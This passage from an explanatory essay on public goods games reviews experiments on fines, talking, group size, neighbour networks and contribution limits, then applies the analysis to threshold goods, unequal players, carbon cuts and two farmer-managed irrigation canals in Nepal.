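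The experiments above differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell why their results vary. In *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025) varied 14 features of the game at once, including group size (2 to 20), the number of rounds (1 to 30) and whether players could talk. They tested 360 conditions with 7,100 people recruited online. Each game with fines had an otherwise identical counterpart without them.

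Fines raised contributions from 73% to 80% of endowments in the first set of games and from 74% to 82% in the second. To compare earnings across games, the researchers used a scale on which 0 is what players earn when nobody contributes and 1 is what they earn when everybody contributes fully. Fines lowered average earnings from 0.71 to 0.63 in the first set and from 0.72 to 0.68 in the second, though the second drop was not quite significant. The effect varied widely between designs. In the second set, where the researchers ran each design 8 to 12 times, fines cut earnings from 0.72 to 0.40 in one design and raised them from 0.63 to 0.81 in another.

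The researchers trained a statistical model on the first set to predict earnings with fines in the second. It accounted for about half of the variation, while the average forecasts of 53 academics and 500 laypeople did little better than always guessing the average. Whether players could talk was by far the most useful predictor, and fines worked better when they could. The option to reward others also helped. The ratio between a fine and its cost barely affected the predictions, although many earlier experiments had focused on it.

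Part of the apparent effect of talking may have nothing to do with fines. The model adjusted for how much each group's counterpart earned without fines, but in the first set this figure came from a single game, so it was imprecise. The model could therefore have counted some of the ordinary benefit of talking as an effect of fines.

The study also qualifies the finding about long games, because fines worked better in longer games only when players could talk. Fehr and Gächter's students could not talk, yet fines became more profitable for them over ten rounds. Perhaps fines had less room to raise contributions in the newer study, since people already gave almost three quarters of their endowments without them. In MIT Sloan's article on the *Science* study, *Integrative experiment design reveals hidden patterns in decades-old social science research* (2026), study co-author Abdullah Almaatouq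 warns against applying the results directly to problems such as vaccination or recycling. He recommends running a similar experiment in the relevant setting.

### Fines in groups of 40

In large groups, the benefit to a punisher depends mainly on the return per token. Suppose one player pays for a fine just large enough to deter free riding, and each token she spends takes three from the offender, which is the usual rate. She recovers the cost if the offender contributes in one later round when the return is 0.4, but needs eight such rounds when it is 0.04.

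Xu and colleagues tested fines in groups of 40 at returns of 0.4 and 0.04, and in groups of four at 0.4 only. At 0.4, fines raised contributions about as much in the large groups as in the small ones, although players in the large groups spent more on them. At 0.04, fines were less effective, and by the last round their effect on contributions was only marginally significant.

Punishment is also harder to spread evenly in large groups. If a quarter of a group of four gives little and every other member assigns one point, the single low contributor receives three points. In a group of 40, ten low contributors share 30 points. If each punisher picks one of the ten at random, about 41% of the low contributors receive fewer than three points. Xu and colleagues found that low contributors in the large groups with the low return were much more likely to escape punishment altogether.

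### Linking the pool to games between neighbours

Hauser, Hendriks and colleagues (2016), in *Think global, act local*, avoided this problem by giving each player only two people to respond to. They had 646 people play 20 rounds in groups of 17 to 60, averaging 39. Each player had 20 units per round, and the multiplication factor was 2. After each round, players played a prisoner's dilemma with each of two fixed neighbours, in which they could pay 6 units to give the neighbour 18.

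In half of the experiment, players saw what their two neighbours had contributed to the pool before deciding whether to help them, while players in the control groups did not see this. Nobody learned the group's total. Contributions fell steadily in the control groups but held up where neighbours could see them, averaging 5.7 units more per round.

When a neighbour had given less than they had, players helped about 20 percentage points less often than players in the control groups did. Low contributors then gave about 2 units more in the next round if both neighbours had refused to help, but did not respond if only one had. This may be because of the payoffs. In a group of 39, a player gains 19 units by keeping all 20, but loses 18 if one neighbour refuses to help and 36 if both do.

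Neighbours refused help too rarely for this calculation to fully explain why players contributed. If a free rider's chance of receiving help falls by 20 percentage points with each neighbour, she loses about 7 units on average, well below the 19 she gains. She may also lose help in later rounds, but many players probably also cared what their neighbours thought of them.

A second experiment used a pool shared by 1,000 people, each with one partner. Contributions again held up when partners could see them, but they were only 1.5 units higher than in the control condition. Players in the control condition saw what a random stranger had given, so information about another person alone cannot explain the difference.

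### Limiting how much players can give

A group can also build its response to free riding into the rules. In an experiment reported in *Institutionalize Reciprocity to Overcome the Public Goods Provision Problem* (Ozono, Kamijo and Shimizu, 2016), groups of four played 20 rounds with 100 points each and a multiplication factor of 1.6. Nobody could give more than 10 points in the first round. The limit rose by 10 whenever everyone gave the maximum, and otherwise fell to the lowest amount anyone had given.

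The limit makes the other players all respond to a free rider in the same way, though it does not target the free rider alone. A player who gives nothing when the limit is 100 gains 60 points. The limit then drops to zero and takes ten rounds to recover, so she loses 330 points even if everyone cooperates from then on.

Judging from earnings, players gave about 54% of their endowments on average, compared with 23% in the ordinary game. When the limit was only a target that players could exceed, contributions were no higher than in the ordinary game. However, the enforced limit kept early contributions low, so it would help little in a very short game.

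### Which addition suits which problem

If members cannot see who contributes, fines and rewards may go to the wrong people. It is better to reveal contributions first, and Hauser and colleagues' results suggest that in a large group, showing each person two neighbours' contributions can be enough. If only an organiser can see contributions, she could enforce a rising limit like the one Ozono and colleagues used.

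In a short game, fines are the best-tested way to raise contributions quickly, but they are likely to leave the group poorer. They make sense if the project matters more than what members lose, and if members are unlikely to punish contributors. Rewards are a better choice if people will interact for a long time and can help each other without giving up much. Letting members talk is worth trying in either case.

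In a large group, letting members fine each other can sustain cooperation if each contribution brings every member a substantial return. If the return is small, linking contributions to relationships between neighbours or colleagues is more promising. This can work only if a free rider would lose more from the end of those relationships than she saves by not contributing.

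## Checking whether a real problem fits the game

In the linear game, every token adds the same amount to the pool and every player draws the same share. Few real problems meet both conditions exactly. Before applying the earlier formulas or experimental results to a real group, an analyst should ask five questions about it:

| Question | What the game assumes | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|---|
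| Who are the players? | N people or bodies that each decide alone | A wrong N gives a wrong return per token |
| Does each contribution add a constant amount? | Each token adds r | Free riding may no longer be dominant |
| Does everyone benefit equally? | Each player gets 1/N of the pool | Each player has her own return and her own minimum δ |
| Can players see contributions? | They see at least the total | They cannot respond to free riding |
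| Will the same players meet again? | They do, with probability δ | Only the one-shot analysis applies |

Uneven returns and unequal players change the analysis most.

### When contributions do not add a constant amount

Suppose the four players in the running example want a footbridge, which takes at least three contributions to build. The pool pays out as before if three or four players contribute. If fewer do, it pays nothing and the contributors lose what they gave.

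| Other players who contribute | Her payoff if she contributes | Her payoff if she free rides | Gain from contributing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 2.5 | −0.5 |

A player who expects exactly two others to contribute now does better by contributing too, because the bridge won't be built without her, so free riding is no longer dominant. Three contributors and one free rider form an equilibrium even in a single round, since a contributor's payoff would fall from 1.5 to 1 if she withdrew, and the free rider's would fall from 2.5 to 2 if he contributed. It is also an equilibrium for everyone to free ride.

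The players now have to settle who contributes. Without an agreement, a player who thinks that each of the others will independently contribute with the same probability loses at least 0.16 on average by contributing, whatever that probability is. But if the four agree beforehand on which three will contribute, none of the three gains by breaking the agreement, so they need no threat of later punishment. If the bridge takes all four contributions, full contribution is an equilibrium, and a player should contribute if she thinks there is at least a 50% chance that the other three all will.

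*Introspection Dynamics with Mutation in Additive Games* (Foster, Knight and Krapohl, 2026) shows that the linear game keeps its equal gains from switching even when players differ in how much they contribute and how productive they are. The bridge game lacks this property. To check a real case, an analyst can ask a would-be contributor whether her help would matter more if others helped too.

Groups can fail to coordinate even when they have a lot to lose. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* (2017) describes an experiment in which groups of six people had €40 each and ten rounds to collect €120. If a group fell short, its members had a 90% chance of losing whatever they had kept. Each player would keep €20 if all six gave €20, but only €4 on average if nobody gave anything. Only about half of the groups reached the target.

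Findings about reciprocity in linear games do not carry over well to threshold games. Wang, Hilbe and Zhang (2026), in *The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games*, ran both kinds with more than 1,600 participants. In pairs playing the linear game, people gave more after their partner had given more. In the threshold game this relation was weak or negative, which makes sense because a partner who gives more leaves less of the threshold to cover.

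Many real goods have an S-shaped return instead of a sharp threshold. Early contributions cover start-up costs and produce little, middle ones produce a lot, and the last ones add almost nothing. A contributor's own return can then exceed 1 in the middle of the range while staying below 1 at both ends. Szolnoki and Perc (2010), in *Impact of critical mass on the evolution of cooperation*, approximated this curve with a single step and simulated players on a lattice who copy successful neighbours. At a return per token of 0.6, contributors die out in the linear version, but here they flourished if the step came at an intermediate number of contributors. When the step required too many contributors, most contributions went to waste and free riders took over.

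With diminishing returns, some contributors get back more than they put in. Suppose four players share a pool that multiplies the first unit by 5, the second by 2 and any further units by 1. The first contributor gets back 1.25, so one player will contribute even if nobody else does. The second would get back only 0.5, although her unit would give the group a net gain of 1. The dilemma then concerns only the second unit, but the players also have to settle who provides the first.

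Cutting carbon emissions has this structure, because the cheapest cuts come first. *Does Unilateral Decarbonization Pay For Itself?* (Bilal and Känzig, 2025) estimates that a ton of carbon dioxide does $1,367 of damage worldwide, of which $226 falls on the United States. If avoiding a ton costs $100, r is 13.7 and the United States gets back $2.26 for each dollar it spends, so the cut is in its own interest. At $240 a ton it gets back only 94 cents, so there is a dilemma. Bilal and Känzig calculate that the United States would gain by decarbonising 86% of its economy on its own. With conventional damage estimates, the same calculation gives 30%.

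The dilemma also disappears if the estimated damage is low enough to put r below 1. Agarwala and Tol (2026), in *Liabilities for the social cost of carbon*, put the worldwide damage at $7 per tonne of carbon, or about $2 per tonne of carbon dioxide. They acknowledge that this is low compared with the literature, mainly because they assume that economic growth makes countries less vulnerable. If they are right, r is below 1 for any cut that costs more than about $2 per tonne of carbon dioxide, which means the cut costs the world more than it saves. Whether an emission cut fits the public goods game therefore depends on the cut and on the damage estimate used.

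### When players differ

If r is 2 and the four players hold 4 units in total, full contribution gives each of them 2 units, however unequal their endowments were. A player who started with 2.5 units would lose half a unit, so no threat could keep her contributing everything.

Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues (2019), in *Social dilemmas among unequals*, give the general condition. They let each player have her own endowment e and her own factor r, which measures how productive her contributions are. Full contribution can be an equilibrium only if every player with an endowment meets the condition

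(δ/N) × (the sum of r × e over the other players) ≥ (1 − r/N) × e

where r and e on the right are her own. The left side is what the others' contributions are expected to bring her in the next round, and the right side is what she saves by free riding now. In the running example this becomes δ ≥ e/(4 − e). The minimum is 1/3 for a player with 1 unit and 0.6 for a player with 1.5, and no δ is high enough for a player who holds half of the total or more.

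When players differ in productivity, equal contributions can be wasteful and hard to sustain. Suppose Anna and Ben play as a pair, and the pool multiplies her contributions by 1.9 and his by 1.3. Anna loses 0.05 on each token she contributes and Ben loses 0.35, so he is more tempted to free ride. With equal endowments, δ has to be at least 0.37. If Anna has about 2.2 times as much as Ben, 0.17 is enough, because Ben gains less by withholding his tokens and loses more if Anna stops contributing. The pair also earns more in total, since more of its money is multiplied by 1.9.

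Hauser and colleagues tested these two factors online with 436 people. Pairs earned most when the more productive partner had three times the other's endowment. When the less productive partner had the larger endowment, cooperation quickly broke down. Wang and colleagues repeated the linear game in person and found the same. Both partners gave everything in 43.5% of rounds when the richer one was more productive, and in 18.3% when the richer one was less productive.

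In their threshold games, however, unequal endowments lowered the pairs' success rate whichever partner was more productive. Partners can reach a target in many ways, and a rich player may think equal amounts are fair while a poor one prefers equal percentages. Advice based only on the linear results could easily be wrong for a group with a target to meet.

Players may even disagree about whether the public good benefits them. Physics World's *US, India and Saudi Arabia could be biggest climate losers* reports a study in which northern Europe, Canada and the former Soviet Union had negative carbon costs in 2020, meaning that a little more warming would have benefited them. Agarwala and Tol object that the study understates the damage in cold countries. The study's researchers pointed out that northern Europe and Canada lead on climate policy while the United States and India, which have some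 of the highest costs, lag behind, so a government's share of the benefit seems to be a poor guide to what it will do.

### A worked case: an irrigation canal in Nepal

*A comparative description of two farmer-managed irrigation systems in Nepal* (Martin and Yoder, 1988) describes two canals that farmers maintain themselves. One, the Thulo Kulo, has carried water 6.5 km along steep hillsides to the fields of Chherlung since 1932. Floods and landslides damage it every monsoon.

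The players are the 105 member households, which together own 60 shares. Holdings range from an eighth of a share to four shares. A share entitles a household to a sixtieth of the water and obliges it to send one worker on each day of routine maintenance. Benefits are therefore very unequal, but duties are unequal in the same proportion.

#### Bounding r

To estimate r, an analyst divides the yearly value of the water by the yearly cost of upkeep. In the four years for which Martin and Yoder give figures, members together worked an average of 2,114 days a year. At the local wage of about 10 rupees a day, their labor was worth about 21,000 rupees a year.

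The value of the water is harder to establish, because Martin and Yoder give no crop prices. But they report that a share sold for 10,000 rupees in 1985. Suppose this price equalled the water's value to the buyer after upkeep, and that the interest rate was 10% a year. Each share then brought a net 1,000 rupees a year, or 60,000 for the whole canal. Adding back the labour gives a total benefit of 81,000 rupees, so r is about 3.8. With an interest rate of 5%, r would be 2.4, and with 20% it would be 6.7. Members also paid cash levies in 1982 and 1983, and counting the average levy as a yearly cost lowers r from 3.8 to 2.3.

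These figures may be too low, because the organisation's committee set the share price, and water cost only about 2% as much as the best rice land it irrigated. The harvest provides a rough upper limit. For r to reach 105, the average household's benefit would have to cover the upkeep of the entire canal. That household harvested about 2.8 tonnes of grain a year from its irrigated fields. Even if all of that grain were due to the canal, r could reach 105 only if a day's wage bought no more than 1.3 kg of grain, barely enough for two adults. So r is almost certainly below N.

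The largest shareholders come closer to gaining from their own labour. A household with four shares receives a fifteenth of the water, so it would gain if r were above 15. At an r of 3.8, it gets back a quarter of what it puts in, while a household with an eighth of a share gets back less than 1%.

#### Checking the other assumptions

Sealing leaks and clearing silt increase the flow little by little, so routine work roughly fits the linear game. Landslide repairs don't fit it, because a landslide can stop the water until members finish the repair, and half a repair is worth nothing. Separate records of the two kinds of work at the Raj Kulo, the older canal nearby, show that routine maintenance took between 926 and 1,453 days a year and emergencies took between 92 and 1,378. The Raj Kulo also had about 1.3 times as much water as its rice needed in the 1982 season, so more water would have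 saved farmers some trouble without growing more rice.

The remaining assumptions hold well. A secretary records who comes to work, and the same households farm the same land year after year. The chance of another season is close to 1, so δ mostly reflects how much farmers value future payoffs. With an interest rate of 10%, δ is about 0.91.

#### Which conclusions survive

Households still have a private incentive to miss a routine day, since even the largest shareholder gets back only a fraction of the value of the work. Repetition could also still sustain contributions. As r rises from 2.3 to 6.7, the minimum δ for the grim trigger falls from 0.43 to 0.14, far below 0.91 throughout. Unequal holdings hardly matter, because labour is proportional to shares. At an r of 3.8, the minimum δ is 0.21 for a household with four shares and 0.26 for one with an eighth of a share.

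The farmers keep the canal open with fines rather than the grim trigger, which would require a household to be about 97% sure of each of the other 104. By the earlier formula, a fine has to exceed 1 − r/N of the value withheld, which comes to 9.60 rupees for a missed day. The Thulo Kulo charged 10. The Raj Kulo charged only 6, which looks too low if a day's work cost a household 10, but its members could also deny water to anyone who did not pay. In an early year of the Thulo Kulo, members took a man's cooking pots and threatened to sell them, and he paid within a day or two.

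Laboratory results about the cost of punishment do not apply here. In most experiments a fine destroys money, but at both canals fines pay for maintenance and improvements, so an absent member who pays the fine has in effect contributed cash. Members can also punish a free rider by cutting off his water while still maintaining the canal for everyone else.

The analysis also helps explain a dispute over emergency labour. In an emergency, both organisations require one man from every household, whatever its allocation of water. On the Thulo Kulo, a household with an eighth of a share then supplies 1/105 of the labour and receives 1/480 of the benefit, so it gains only if r is above about 4.6. r may well be that high when a whole rice crop is at risk, but not for a minor repair. In 1983, members of the Raj Kulo with small allocations protested that the rule was unfair. The meeting kept the rule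 but decided to be careful to declare only real emergencies.

### Giving to a pool and taking from a stock

The farmers also have to divide the water, and SES Library's *Argali Raj Kulo (Jethi Kulo) Irrigation System, Argali Village Panchayat, Southern Nepal* (2025) treats this as a separate dilemma from upkeep. Sharing water is a commons problem, in which people decide how much to take rather than how much to give. What one person uses is no longer there for anyone else, so the group suffers if people take too much.

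The difference matters most when people take from a stock that can run out. Suppose four boats share a stock of 100 tonnes of fish, which grows by 20% each year before the boats go out. If each boat takes 5 tonnes a year, the stock returns to 100 every year. If each takes 10, it falls to 80, then 56, then 27, and in the fourth year there are fewer than 40 tonnes left to catch.

The public goods game has no shrinking stock. Its pool starts empty in every round, so a group that has stopped contributing can start again and do as well as before. A fishing community that stops overfishing in the fifth year cannot do as well as before, because fewer fish remain. The formulas for δ assume that payoffs stay constant after a breakdown, so they do not apply to a shrinking stock. Fishers who overfish in retaliation also reduce their own future catch.

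Canal water lies between the two cases. Taking too much leaves neighbours short today but does not reduce tomorrow's flow. *Coping with Asymmetries in the Commons* (Ostrom and Gardner, 1993) shows that sharing the water is still linked to repairing the canal. Farmers at the far end have little reason to help with repairs if those upstream take all the water, so upstream farmers who want that help have a reason to bargain.

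Notched weirs on the Thulo Kulo keep this problem small by dividing the flow in fixed proportions. In 1982, a branch near the head of the canal was entitled to 9.5% of the water and received 10.2%, while one near the tail was entitled to 21.8% and received 20.6%. On a canal without such weirs, an analyst who modelled only the upkeep would probably be too optimistic about the farmers at the tail.

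### Does the laboratory game predict behaviour elsewhere?

Even if the payoffs fit, people may behave differently in a village than at a computer terminal, though some laboratory patterns hold under less artificial conditions. Pereda and colleagues slowed the game to one decision a day for two weeks, in groups of 100 and 1,000 with r fixed at 10. Contributions began at just under half of the endowment and followed the same course in both group sizes, though they fell more slowly than in typical experiments with small groups. The restart effect also appears among the borrowers in Sierra Leone, whose repayments recovered with each new loan.

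In Pereda and colleagues' experiment, small changes in what people saw affected their behaviour more than a tenfold change in group size did. Some groups of 100 saw how many people had given each amount, but not the average, and these groups split into people who gave everything and people who gave nothing. Any forecast for a real group therefore depends on how its members learn what the others gave, and few groups learn this from a screen as the participants did.

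Capraro and Barcelo (2015) report in *Group Size Effect on Cooperation in One-Shot Social Dilemmas II* that most field studies find that medium-sized groups cooperate best, while laboratory studies had found that larger groups do better, worse or equally well. They suspected that the payoffs caused this difference, since most real goods have a limit beyond which further help adds little.

Capraro and Barcelo had 1,195 people make a single choice in groups of 3 to 100. Contributing cost 10 cents and gave every member 5 cents, but only the first ten contributions counted. Cooperation rose with group size up to 15 members and then slowly declined. The laboratory results matched the field pattern once the payoffs resembled those in the field. This is a good reason to check the payoffs before attributing a mismatch to the laboratory setting, though Capraro and Barcelo acknowledge that other influences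 in the field, such as members enforcing the rules on one another, could contribute to the same curve.

Work on the canals did not decline over time, as contributions do in the most familiar laboratory result. Members of the Raj Kulo did 1,120 days of routine work in 1961 and 1,271 in 1983. This looks much more like an experiment with fines than one without them. The important difference is that the farmers had to devise and enforce their own fines, whereas an experimenter supplies them. Ostrom and Gardner point to field and experimental evidence that people who share a resource often do make and enforce their own rules, and that the rules work. That evidence may somewhat overstate their success, because a canal whose members stopped repairing it is less likely to survive for researchers to study.

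All these comparisons are between groups, so they do not show whether a person who gives generously in the game also turns up to clear silt. They are therefore no basis for using the game to pick out a village's free riders. Where a group keeps attendance records, as the groups at both canals do, a researcher could test this directly by having the members play the game and comparing what each of them gives with the number of days that person has worked.
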